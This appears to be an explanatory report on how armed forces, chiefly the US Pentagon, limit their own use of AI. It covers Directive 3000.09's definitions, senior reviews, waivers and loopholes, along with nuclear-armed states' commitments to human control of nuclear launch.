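# Military self-restraint on AI: why armed forces limit their own use of it, and whether the limits last

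## What counts as a military limiting its own use of AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and, in a few weapons, choose what to hit. Some of them also restrict that use. A self-imposed limit is a rule or promise by which a defence establishment restricts its own use of AI or automation. The defence establishment means the uniformed services together with the civilian ministry or department that directs them. The best-known limit is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 to govern autonomy in weapons. (The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" serves for both names.)

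In May 2026 two senior figures in that department seemed to want opposite things on AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops had to be "very careful" about bringing AI into lethal operations, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He also promised that there would always be a human in the loop, White and Schogol (2026) report in *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*. His superior, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, was pressing for speed. In January he had told SpaceX employees that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He has kept pressing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which his project chiefs aim to have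 a new command for drones and robots in initial operation by October 2027.

Bradley and Hegseth disagree over whether armed forces should hold back further than the law already requires. Bradley is not simply the cautious one, since his command is the only one that supplies forces to the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the April 2026 Senate statement that Small Wars Journal excerpted. Nor is Hegseth simply reckless, since he accepts one limit, the law, and has insisted that the Pentagon may use the technology in any legal way it sees fit. A promise to obey the law of armed conflict only repeats an existing duty, but a promise that a person will approve every strike goes further, because that law has no express rule requiring such approval.

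### Weapons, software and the "loop"

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's own definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is an example. It detects and attacks an enemy radar that nobody picked out beforehand. The directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. These select and engage targets themselves while a person watches and can stop them, an arrangement called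 "human on the loop". One example is a warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot launches at one chosen aircraft qualifies, even though it steers itself the whole way. The usual phrase for this is "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each engagement, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that the phrase only roughly matches the Pentagon's category. The match is rough because the category includes "target groups". An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank wherever it appears. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after a scout has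 spotted it, only for the tanks to scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets no fixed degree of control. It doesn't use the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop". Bradley's promise is therefore stricter than his department's written rule.

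Users may let a weapon do less than it can. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on" the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. So the same drone can fall into either category, depending on the procedure its users follow. This is a very pure form of self-restraint, but it is nearly invisible to outsiders. The UN reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted alone, which the manufacturer disputes. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone are also uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,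 denies that anyone has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, then calls the V2U fully autonomous in the next sentence.

Much military AI is not built into weapons. Decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action to people, who then decide. The Pentagon's main one is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for intelligence and targeting. According to a Georgetown University case study cited by AP, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best recent American unit, with 2,000 fewer people. A human still made each decision. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them enough (automation bias), and a person who quickly approves a long list of proposals may have only nominal control.

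Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so on its face it excludes software of this kind. The CSIS analysts would treat software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a further human decision, arguing that the definition should cover the software that actually makes the lethal decision. Although they want the United States to field such systems sooner, their wider definition would bring more software under review.

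The remaining field is nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites detect a launch, officers judge whether the warning is real, a head of government decides, and crews carry out the order. AI could be used at any of these steps, so a state that forbids a machine to make the decision could still use AI to produce the warning on which the decision is based.

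### Who speaks for "the military"

Commanders use the weapons and answer for what those weapons hit. Military and civilian lawyers check each new weapon against the law of war. Testers check whether it works when an enemy is trying to fool it. Civilian officials write the policy, sign the approvals and answer to an elected leader. They can all disagree in good faith, because a weapon may be lawful but unreliable, or reliable on the test range but unsuitable for a crowded town. A commander whose troops are dying may want an untested weapon right away, while another may refuse it because it could fire on friendly troops.

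Officials sometimes seem to disagree about military AI when they are describing different software. AP reported that officials at Special Operations Command described AI as a way to take dull work off their troops, while a Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, described tools that find targets and speed up strikes. Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre behind the artillery study, told AP that both descriptions are true. A limit on one kind of software need not affect the other.

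Veterans and serving soldiers also write in their own names. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment over autonomous weapons. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, published the essay, which is evidence of what some soldiers think but does not bind anyone.

### From a remark to a missing wire

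Some limits are harder to undo than others. A commander's remark is the weakest form, because his successor need not repeat it. It still tells subordinates what he expects, and Bradley can back up his remark because his command tests its AI tools before deployment.

Ethical principles are firmer, because an institution adopts them in writing, but they are broad. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most practical, because it requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. NATO adopted its own principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024.

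Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, is closer to daily practice. Commanders follow it with some discretion, and their superiors can rewrite it quietly. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets. The public learned of it in June, when Bloomberg obtained internal documents (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

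An internal directive has the force of an order, but a superior can change it quickly. Besides the American directive, Britain has Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, whose standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update Directive 3000.09. He also used one sentence to rescind an earlier presidential memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that he worried a rapid rewrite would put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

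A unilateral declaration is a state's statement to other governments, as when a nuclear power announces that humans will keep control of launch. Nobody can enforce it, but rivals and allies will see if the state abandons it. A joint statement also gives each state partners who are entitled to object if it does so. According to The Cove, 42 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in September 2025 to the group of government experts that has discussed the subject at the UN for years.

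A statute comes from a legislature, so strictly it is not self-imposed. It matters because it can stop a defence secretary from changing or dropping an internal rule alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's draft of the 2026 defence bill would write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons.

A physical design limit can outlast all of these, because no order can make a weapon use a capability it lacks. For example, a munition with no sensor that could recognise a target cannot search for one. Restrictions in software are easier to remove. The Pentagon requires that its weapons allow rapid reprogramming so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour, and engineers could presumably lift a restriction just as quickly.

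This ranking is only rough. A detailed directive that officers obey every day may restrain a military more than a vaguely worded, treaty-like declaration, and a statute with a broad exception may restrain it less than either.

### Forbidding and reviewing

A more important difference, across all these forms, is between limits that forbid a use and limits that allow it once certain officials have reviewed it. The Senate draft would prohibit the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Directive 3000.09 bans no class of autonomous weapon outright, but requires senior officials to approve some of them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported experts' view that the 2023 revision had turned a vague process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits on development.

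People often mistake a review requirement for a ban. Just Security considers it natural to read the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. That may well describe present practice, but the directive includes a process for approving such weapons, and officials who use it break no rule.

A review can still restrain a military's use of AI because it takes time, makes named people responsible, and can end in a refusal. How much it restrains that use depends on how often officials reject a weapon or send it back for changes, so an outsider would need those figures to judge its effect.

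### Three questions to ask of any limit

How much a rule limits the military depends on its wording. The Senate draft would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS observes that the text does not spell out what that judgment would look like. A rule worded this way clearly forbids planning attacks with no human involvement, but little else.

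The strength of a limit depends partly on who can waive it. A waiver is a senior official's permission to skip a required review. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense grant one "in cases of urgent military need". An exception that one person can grant is easier to obtain than one that needs several signatures or a vote, and urgent need is most common in war, when the limit would matter most. The power to rewrite the rule for all cases is separate, and in the American system it belongs to the secretary and, above him, the president.

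For most internal rules, only a small number of people inside the department could tell if someone broke them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy would like to know what a weapon will and won't do on its own. But it also means that a legislator or an ally may be unable to tell whether a limit still holds or officials have quietly abandoned it. The Senate draft would change this only for Congress, by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to it.

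## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

The Pentagon discloses little about how it applies Directive 3000.09, but the text is public, so anyone can work out which weapons it covers and what their developers have to prove. The directive requires less than many people think, including some inside the Pentagon.

### Where the directive came from

Ashton Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest post. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy official, had led the group that drafted it, according to C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had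 released their own report on the subject two days before Carter signed. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a large bureaucracy needs more than two days to write a directive.

In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) recalls worrying about an imagined scene in which he stood before news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders and told reporters, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He considered that answer immoral.

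The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the chance that a weapon fails in a way that leads to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that nobody intended to hit. A Federation of American Scientists notice at the time quoted the possible causes of failure, which include coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. So the drafters treated autonomy mainly as a problem of reliability and responsibility, and largely left aside whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. The department had also received less cautious advice that summer, when the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged it to use autonomy "more aggressively".

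The original was due to expire in November 2022 unless it was renewed. Kathleen Hicks, one of Carter's later successors, signed a new version in January 2023, and President Trump told the Pentagon to update that version in June 2026. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for Hicks, told reporters that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, though it grew from 15 pages to 24.

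### Duties for every weapon in scope

The directive's general duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so they cover even an ordinary homing missile. They do not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Some of these exclusions are uncontroversial, such as that of unguided bombs, which do not select targets. The exclusion of mines is odder, because an armed mine attacks whatever sets it off without an operator intervening, which comes close to the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. Because unarmed vehicles are excluded, if a surveillance drone searches for targets by itself and a missile battery then fires at what it finds, the directive covers the missile but not the drone.

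Every covered weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately loose. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The *Primer* interprets the requirement to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand.

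Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives an example of how early that human judgment can come. A pilot fires a future air-to-air missile into an area where the enemy is jamming communications. The missile switches on its seeker, finds a target with an image-recognition algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts this as human judgment because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator chose to launch. He argues that the missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker. But a smarter seeker can do more of the target selection, so the launch decision determines less of what is hit than it used to, and the directive doesn't specify how much it must determine.

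The directive is more concrete about testing and design. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions on and off. If engineers change the software after the main operational tests, they must test again to make sure they haven't degraded a critical safety feature. These duties apply however the department buys the weapon.

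Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compared the old and new texts line by line and found that some requirements had become stricter and others looser. The limit on geographic area was new, and in his reading it means that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But where the 2012 text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence". A new definition of failure also specifies that minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The directive puts no number on "sufficient" or "acceptable". One senior official oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the real standard depends on thresholds outside the directive.

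### The two senior reviews

Most weapons are subject only to these duties and the ordinary checks on any new weapon. An autonomous weapon outside a few exempt classes also needs two rounds of approval from three senior officials.

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-ranking military officer) must all agree. The same rule applies before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

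For a major programme, formal development starts at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, after the research, early prototypes and initial experiments. A laboratory can therefore build and try out almost anything without asking the three officials. "Fielding", however, means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, and the definition includes prototypes, so a service that wanted to rush an experimental autonomous weapon to a war zone would still need the second approval.

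At the first review, the officials look mostly at design and plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that attacks will stay within a set time and area, that the design and intended use together account for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that a testing plan and a preliminary legal review exist. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated that operators can exercise that judgment, tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. The lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could make the weapon fail later.

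Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. Scharre considers this one of the most consequential 2023 additions to the directive. It matters most for weapons that rely on machine learning, because their developers may retrain them often, and someone has to decide each time whether the difference is substantial.

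The 2023 text also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group prepares the paperwork for the senior officials and, when a service asks, advises whether a weapon needs review, but it makes no decisions. Scharre notes that under the old text it was unclear where to ask that question. The acquisition process also had no step at which someone had to consider it. Programme staff are now supposed to record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

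The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews for a weapon that is urgently needed. Scharre calls this an escape clause and notes a small change in its wording. The 2012 text let the two under secretaries then involved "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs request a waiver. The new text lists four officials joined by "or", so in theory any one of them can request a waiver while the others object. The waiver covers only the approvals and the section that sets out their criteria. The testing duties and the separate duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so as written, an urgent weapon must still go through both. But without the senior reviews, none of the three senior officials has to verify that it did.

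### Three weapons and the flow chart

The 2023 text includes a one-page flow chart of four questions for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon does not need the review.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or do its developers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Does it defend crewed vehicles or staffed installations against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, with an operator supervising, and does it fire only at equipment?
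3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, with an operator supervising, and does it fire only at equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The directive exempts some defensive autonomous weapons from senior review. One is the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed on ships since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The gun then picks its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition. It doesn't need senior review because it protects a ship with people on board, an operator supervises it, and it fires at missiles and aircraft in an attack too fast for human reactions.

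This exemption depends on how the ship uses the gun. If a captain left it on automatic to sink any boat that approached a blockaded port, it would no longer be defending the ship against a sudden attack, and commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt classes. Scharre points out that putting such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel required senior approval under the 2012 text, but since 2023 it has been exempt under the third question.

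The second example is a drone that homes on a tank an operator chose. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone from the American company AeroVironment, worked roughly like this and could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the radio link, according to Just Security. Because the drone is semi-autonomous, the answer to the flow chart's first question is yes, and no review follows. The drone may steer, track and time its own attack, so long as a person selected the tank. A missile that locks on to its target only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, provided that its crew follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view. A weapon can therefore qualify as semi-autonomous despite some chance that it will hit the wrong tank.

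That answer would change if the drone also had a mode in which it chose tanks for itself. Since 2023 a weapon with both kinds of mode has needed review, even if its users expect to rely on the semi-autonomous one. The wording leaves some slack, because it depends on how the developers intend the weapon to function. A drone that could choose its own targets after a software change, but that nobody officially intends to use that way, arguably still avoids review.

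The third example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Suppose it searches for air-defence radars and strikes any it recognises, as Israel's Harpy does. The answer to all four questions is no. Nobody selected the particular radar, the drone isn't defending anything, and it carries explosives. So it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Giving the operator an abort button wouldn't exempt it, because a supervised weapon that uses lethal force is exempt from review only when it is defending something.

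Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well. He thinks algorithms can more plausibly learn to pick out ships and aircraft than to judge whether a particular person is a combatant. On that view, a drone that hunts radars ought to be one of the easier cases to approve, and one that hunts infantry one of the hardest. But the directive doesn't rule out either, and the three officials could approve the infantry-hunting drone if they were satisfied with the evidence for it.

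### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

Even senior people in the American military have misunderstood the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he "is simply wrong". The mistake mattered in his job, because even the 2012 text exempted human-supervised weapons from senior review if they defended occupied bases against sudden or massed attack. Some automatic defences against drones would therefore have needed no such review, let alone a human approving every shot.

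Carter may have contributed to the confusion. Asked as defence secretary whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons, he said no and cited the directive as the official policy. Yet in the same essay he calls the phrase "man in the loop" technically ignorant and "utterly infeasible" as a rule, because such machines are meant to act faster than people and often out of contact with them. The two statements are consistent only if "truly autonomous" means a weapon with no human judgment behind it. Very few weapons would meet that description, since somebody always decides to launch.

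Outsiders also misread the directive. *US killer robot policy*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for controls on military robots, says that people wrongly saw the directive as cautious and that some even read it as a ten-year moratorium. The moratorium reading may come from the original directive's expiry date, which was ten years after Carter signed it.

Horowitz argues that the phrase "human in the loop" causes confusion. In one sense, he says, there is always a human in the loop, because a commander approves the mission and sends the forces. But people hear a promise that a human will approve each shot. The directive does not require that, and many existing guided weapons would not meet that standard. He would rather drop the word "loop" for conventional weapons and talk about human responsibility. That would be more accurate, but it would also make it harder for the public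 to notice when a machine had taken over the choice of targets.

### Does it restrain anything?

Critics regard the directive as permission to develop autonomous weapons, subject to some paperwork. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch grants that the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes, but judges the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." In her view, it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as the developers follow existing law and principles. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give commanders and project managers a "green light".

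Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, found what looks like a loophole in the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He argued that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending its own platform. For example, a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself could wander near enemy tanks and open fire without any senior official having reviewed the weapon, because tanks count as equipment even with people inside. Scharre noticed a related gap. The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only defense against sudden or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

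The loophole is narrower than the robot dog example suggests. An operator must still supervise the cannon and be able to stop it, the testing duties still apply, and programme staff would have to record a judgment that a supply robot with a tank-killing gun was only defending itself. But those staff would belong to the programme that wants the weapon. Since 2023, the supervisor of an exempt defensive weapon has also no longer needed to be in the same place as the weapon. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, the weapon may keep firing with nobody watching. That could save a base whose enemy jams its communications just before a missile attack, but it could also let a malfunction continue. Firing without supervision is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a supervised weapon, which is one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

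Horowitz concedes to his critics that the directive prohibits nothing, and describes the reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules. He argues that any weapon should have to work properly and be usable within the law, and that a developer who can prove this has nothing to fear. In his view, the reviews add a second look at weapons that would "raise eyebrows", which gives soldiers more reason to trust the weapons that pass.

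Even if the checklist only repeats existing rules, the directive probably restrains the services by changing who has to be convinced. A service that wants a weapon can convince itself that the tests went well. It is harder to convince three senior officials from different parts of the department, each of whom can refuse approval and must review the weapon once on paper and again after testing. The 2023 text also added requirements to the checklist, such as accounting for risks to non-targets, which give a sceptical official specific grounds for refusing.

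Carter's essay makes the general case for this kind of safeguard. He compares the review of sensitive AI products to the safety testing of vaccines before their release. He also cites the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed after regulators reportedly failed to check changes to the flight controls thoroughly. That aircraft had gone through a review process, so the example also shows that a review is not enough if the checking is poor.

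The directive may also have restrained the military by accident. Horowitz complains that myths about it have held back American autonomous weapons, because developers feared bureaucratic obstacles that did not exist and many people inside the Pentagon believed such weapons were prohibited. If he is right, the directive may have restrained the military most when people misread it, and his office removed some of that restraint by clarifying it.

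### What outsiders know about the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been "required to undergo" senior review. In May 2022, nearly ten years after the directive was issued, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2019 answer could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that call for review, or that any weapon that did had received a waiver. A third possibility is that the candidates weren't far enough along in development. In early 2023 even the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, were still experiments, which need no approval. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid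 review. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the last would mean that the directive was holding developers back.

After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its reviews of autonomous weapons. Five days after the revision took effect, officials told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they couldn't comment on specific weapons. That August, a senior defence expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process under the new text, but would not elaborate because the matter was "not unclassified". This is the nearest thing to public confirmation that reviews have taken place, but the expert did not say how many there had been, which weapons they covered or what was decided. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had still not publicly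 confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

Nobody outside the government can say how many weapons the three officials have approved, whether they have ever rejected one, or whether a deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver. Congress should know more, because a law for the 2025 fiscal year requires an annual report to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a later law requires notice of waivers. Neither the reports nor the notices have to be made public. Just Security mentions reports of an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, called Project Whiplash. If the finished craft find and attack targets on their own, they will need both approvals or a waiver. Judging by its record since 2023, the Pentagon would decline to say which they received.

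## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI and nuclear launch?

Governments have been readier to promise human control over nuclear launch than over any other use of force. The United States has explicitly promised to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear weapons, although Directive 3000.09 avoids the word "loop". The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last revised in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

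The seven states have not all promised the same thing. Some statements cover only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand. AI is much more likely to be involved in producing that information than in making the decision.

### From a sensor to a launch order

The United States is the easiest example because it publishes more about its nuclear command system than its rivals do about theirs. The process begins with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars, which track the missile later in its flight.

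US Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the warning system, but US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the software that fuses the sensor data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. New software could therefore change what the nuclear commander sees even if Strategic Command did not buy it. Correll answered those questions in 2025 as the nominee to lead Strategic Command, which he now leads. He promised "rigorous oversight" of the warning system, including certification and end-to-end testing.

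Early warning already relies on partly automated equipment, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives examples of what AI could add. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is behaving oddly. Detecting sensor problems could be very valuable, because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

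If a filter like this lets a false track through, an officer can still question the warning, but if it discards a real missile as noise, nobody further along sees anything to question. So a human who approves every warning has no control over the warnings the software suppresses.

The next step is to combine and interpret the data. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Correll also wants to feed the warning system data from sensors outside the established network. As more data arrive, sorting them without AI becomes harder.

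Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is an attack, which takes political and military context that software may lack. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and missile tests, and mistakes one in 100,000 of them for an attack. That produces one false alarm a century. If real attacks also come about once a century, and the system catches every one, then half of its alarms are false. An officer who knows that relations are calm can conclude that a particular alarm is probably false, and may conclude the opposite if a war has just begun. Software can do the same only if someone has given it that knowledge.

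If the warning looks real, the president needs options. Strategic Command writes the war plans, and its commander gives military advice. AI could help here by choosing targets, matching weapons to them, estimating casualties or predicting how the enemy would respond. Much of this work happens long before a crisis, when there is more time to check it. But a president with a few minutes to decide will probably choose from the options already prepared, so the people or software that drew them up will have made part of the decision.

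Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons or call it off, and Correll told the senators that this should not change. In the American case, "human control" therefore means that one person decides, and no one else has to agree.

The order then has to reach the forces. The Defense Information Systems Agency manages essential parts of the communications network, and its director is responsible for the network's cyber defences. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions AI for cyber defence as an area of nuclear command where the Pentagon is still making progress. Such a tool could delay a launch order or an order to stop if it wrongly cut off part of the network during a crisis, even though it makes no decision about nuclear weapons.

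Finally, crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos carry out the order. A state could automate this step too, as the Soviet Union partly did during the Cold War.

Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Three months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Both can be right, because AI can reach nuclear command through projects that nobody labels nuclear. The Defense Innovation Unit's project, for example, covers space and missile threats in general. According to Correll's answers, Strategic Command and Space Command are also working together on Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, whose requirements include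 the warning and attack-assessment system. A tool built for missile defense may end up informing a decision about whether to launch nuclear missiles.

### The American and allied promises

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, recommended that the leading powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The recommendation covers only authorisation, and several governments have since gone further.

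In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. The promise therefore openly allows for AI in those systems. Because it protects *political* control, it seems to be mainly about the prime minister's authority. It leaves unclear whether people must also control the warning and advice that reach the prime minister.

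Two months later, France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states may have nuclear weapons and the other members agree not to acquire them. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. This covers the warning and advice that come before a decision as well as the crews who carry it out. But the promise is limited to "critical" actions, which the governments did not list.

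In October 2022 the Biden administration made a similar promise in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The review replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and referred to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The mention of termination is unusual, and means that a machine should not call off a strike by itself either, which matters if an enemy can deceive the machine.

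"In the loop" is arguably a weaker phrase than "control", which suggests some ability to change the result. A person in the loop can approve something without understanding it. Horowitz's complaint about "in the loop" applies here too.

The best-known statement, and one of the narrowest, came on November 16, 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not cover how the decision is informed or carried out, and affirming a need is not quite a commitment to meet it. The statement matters mostly because China had not agreed to anything of the kind with the United States before. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains.

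Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The section makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as entering a code, so the policy rules out an arrangement in which missiles launch unless somebody stops them. The section also says AI should not compromise how the weapons work or the validation of messages from command authorities. The human-action requirement covers carrying out the decision, so it would not stop software from writing the president's warning or options. The section is only a statement of policy, and it uses "should", where a prohibition would use "shall".

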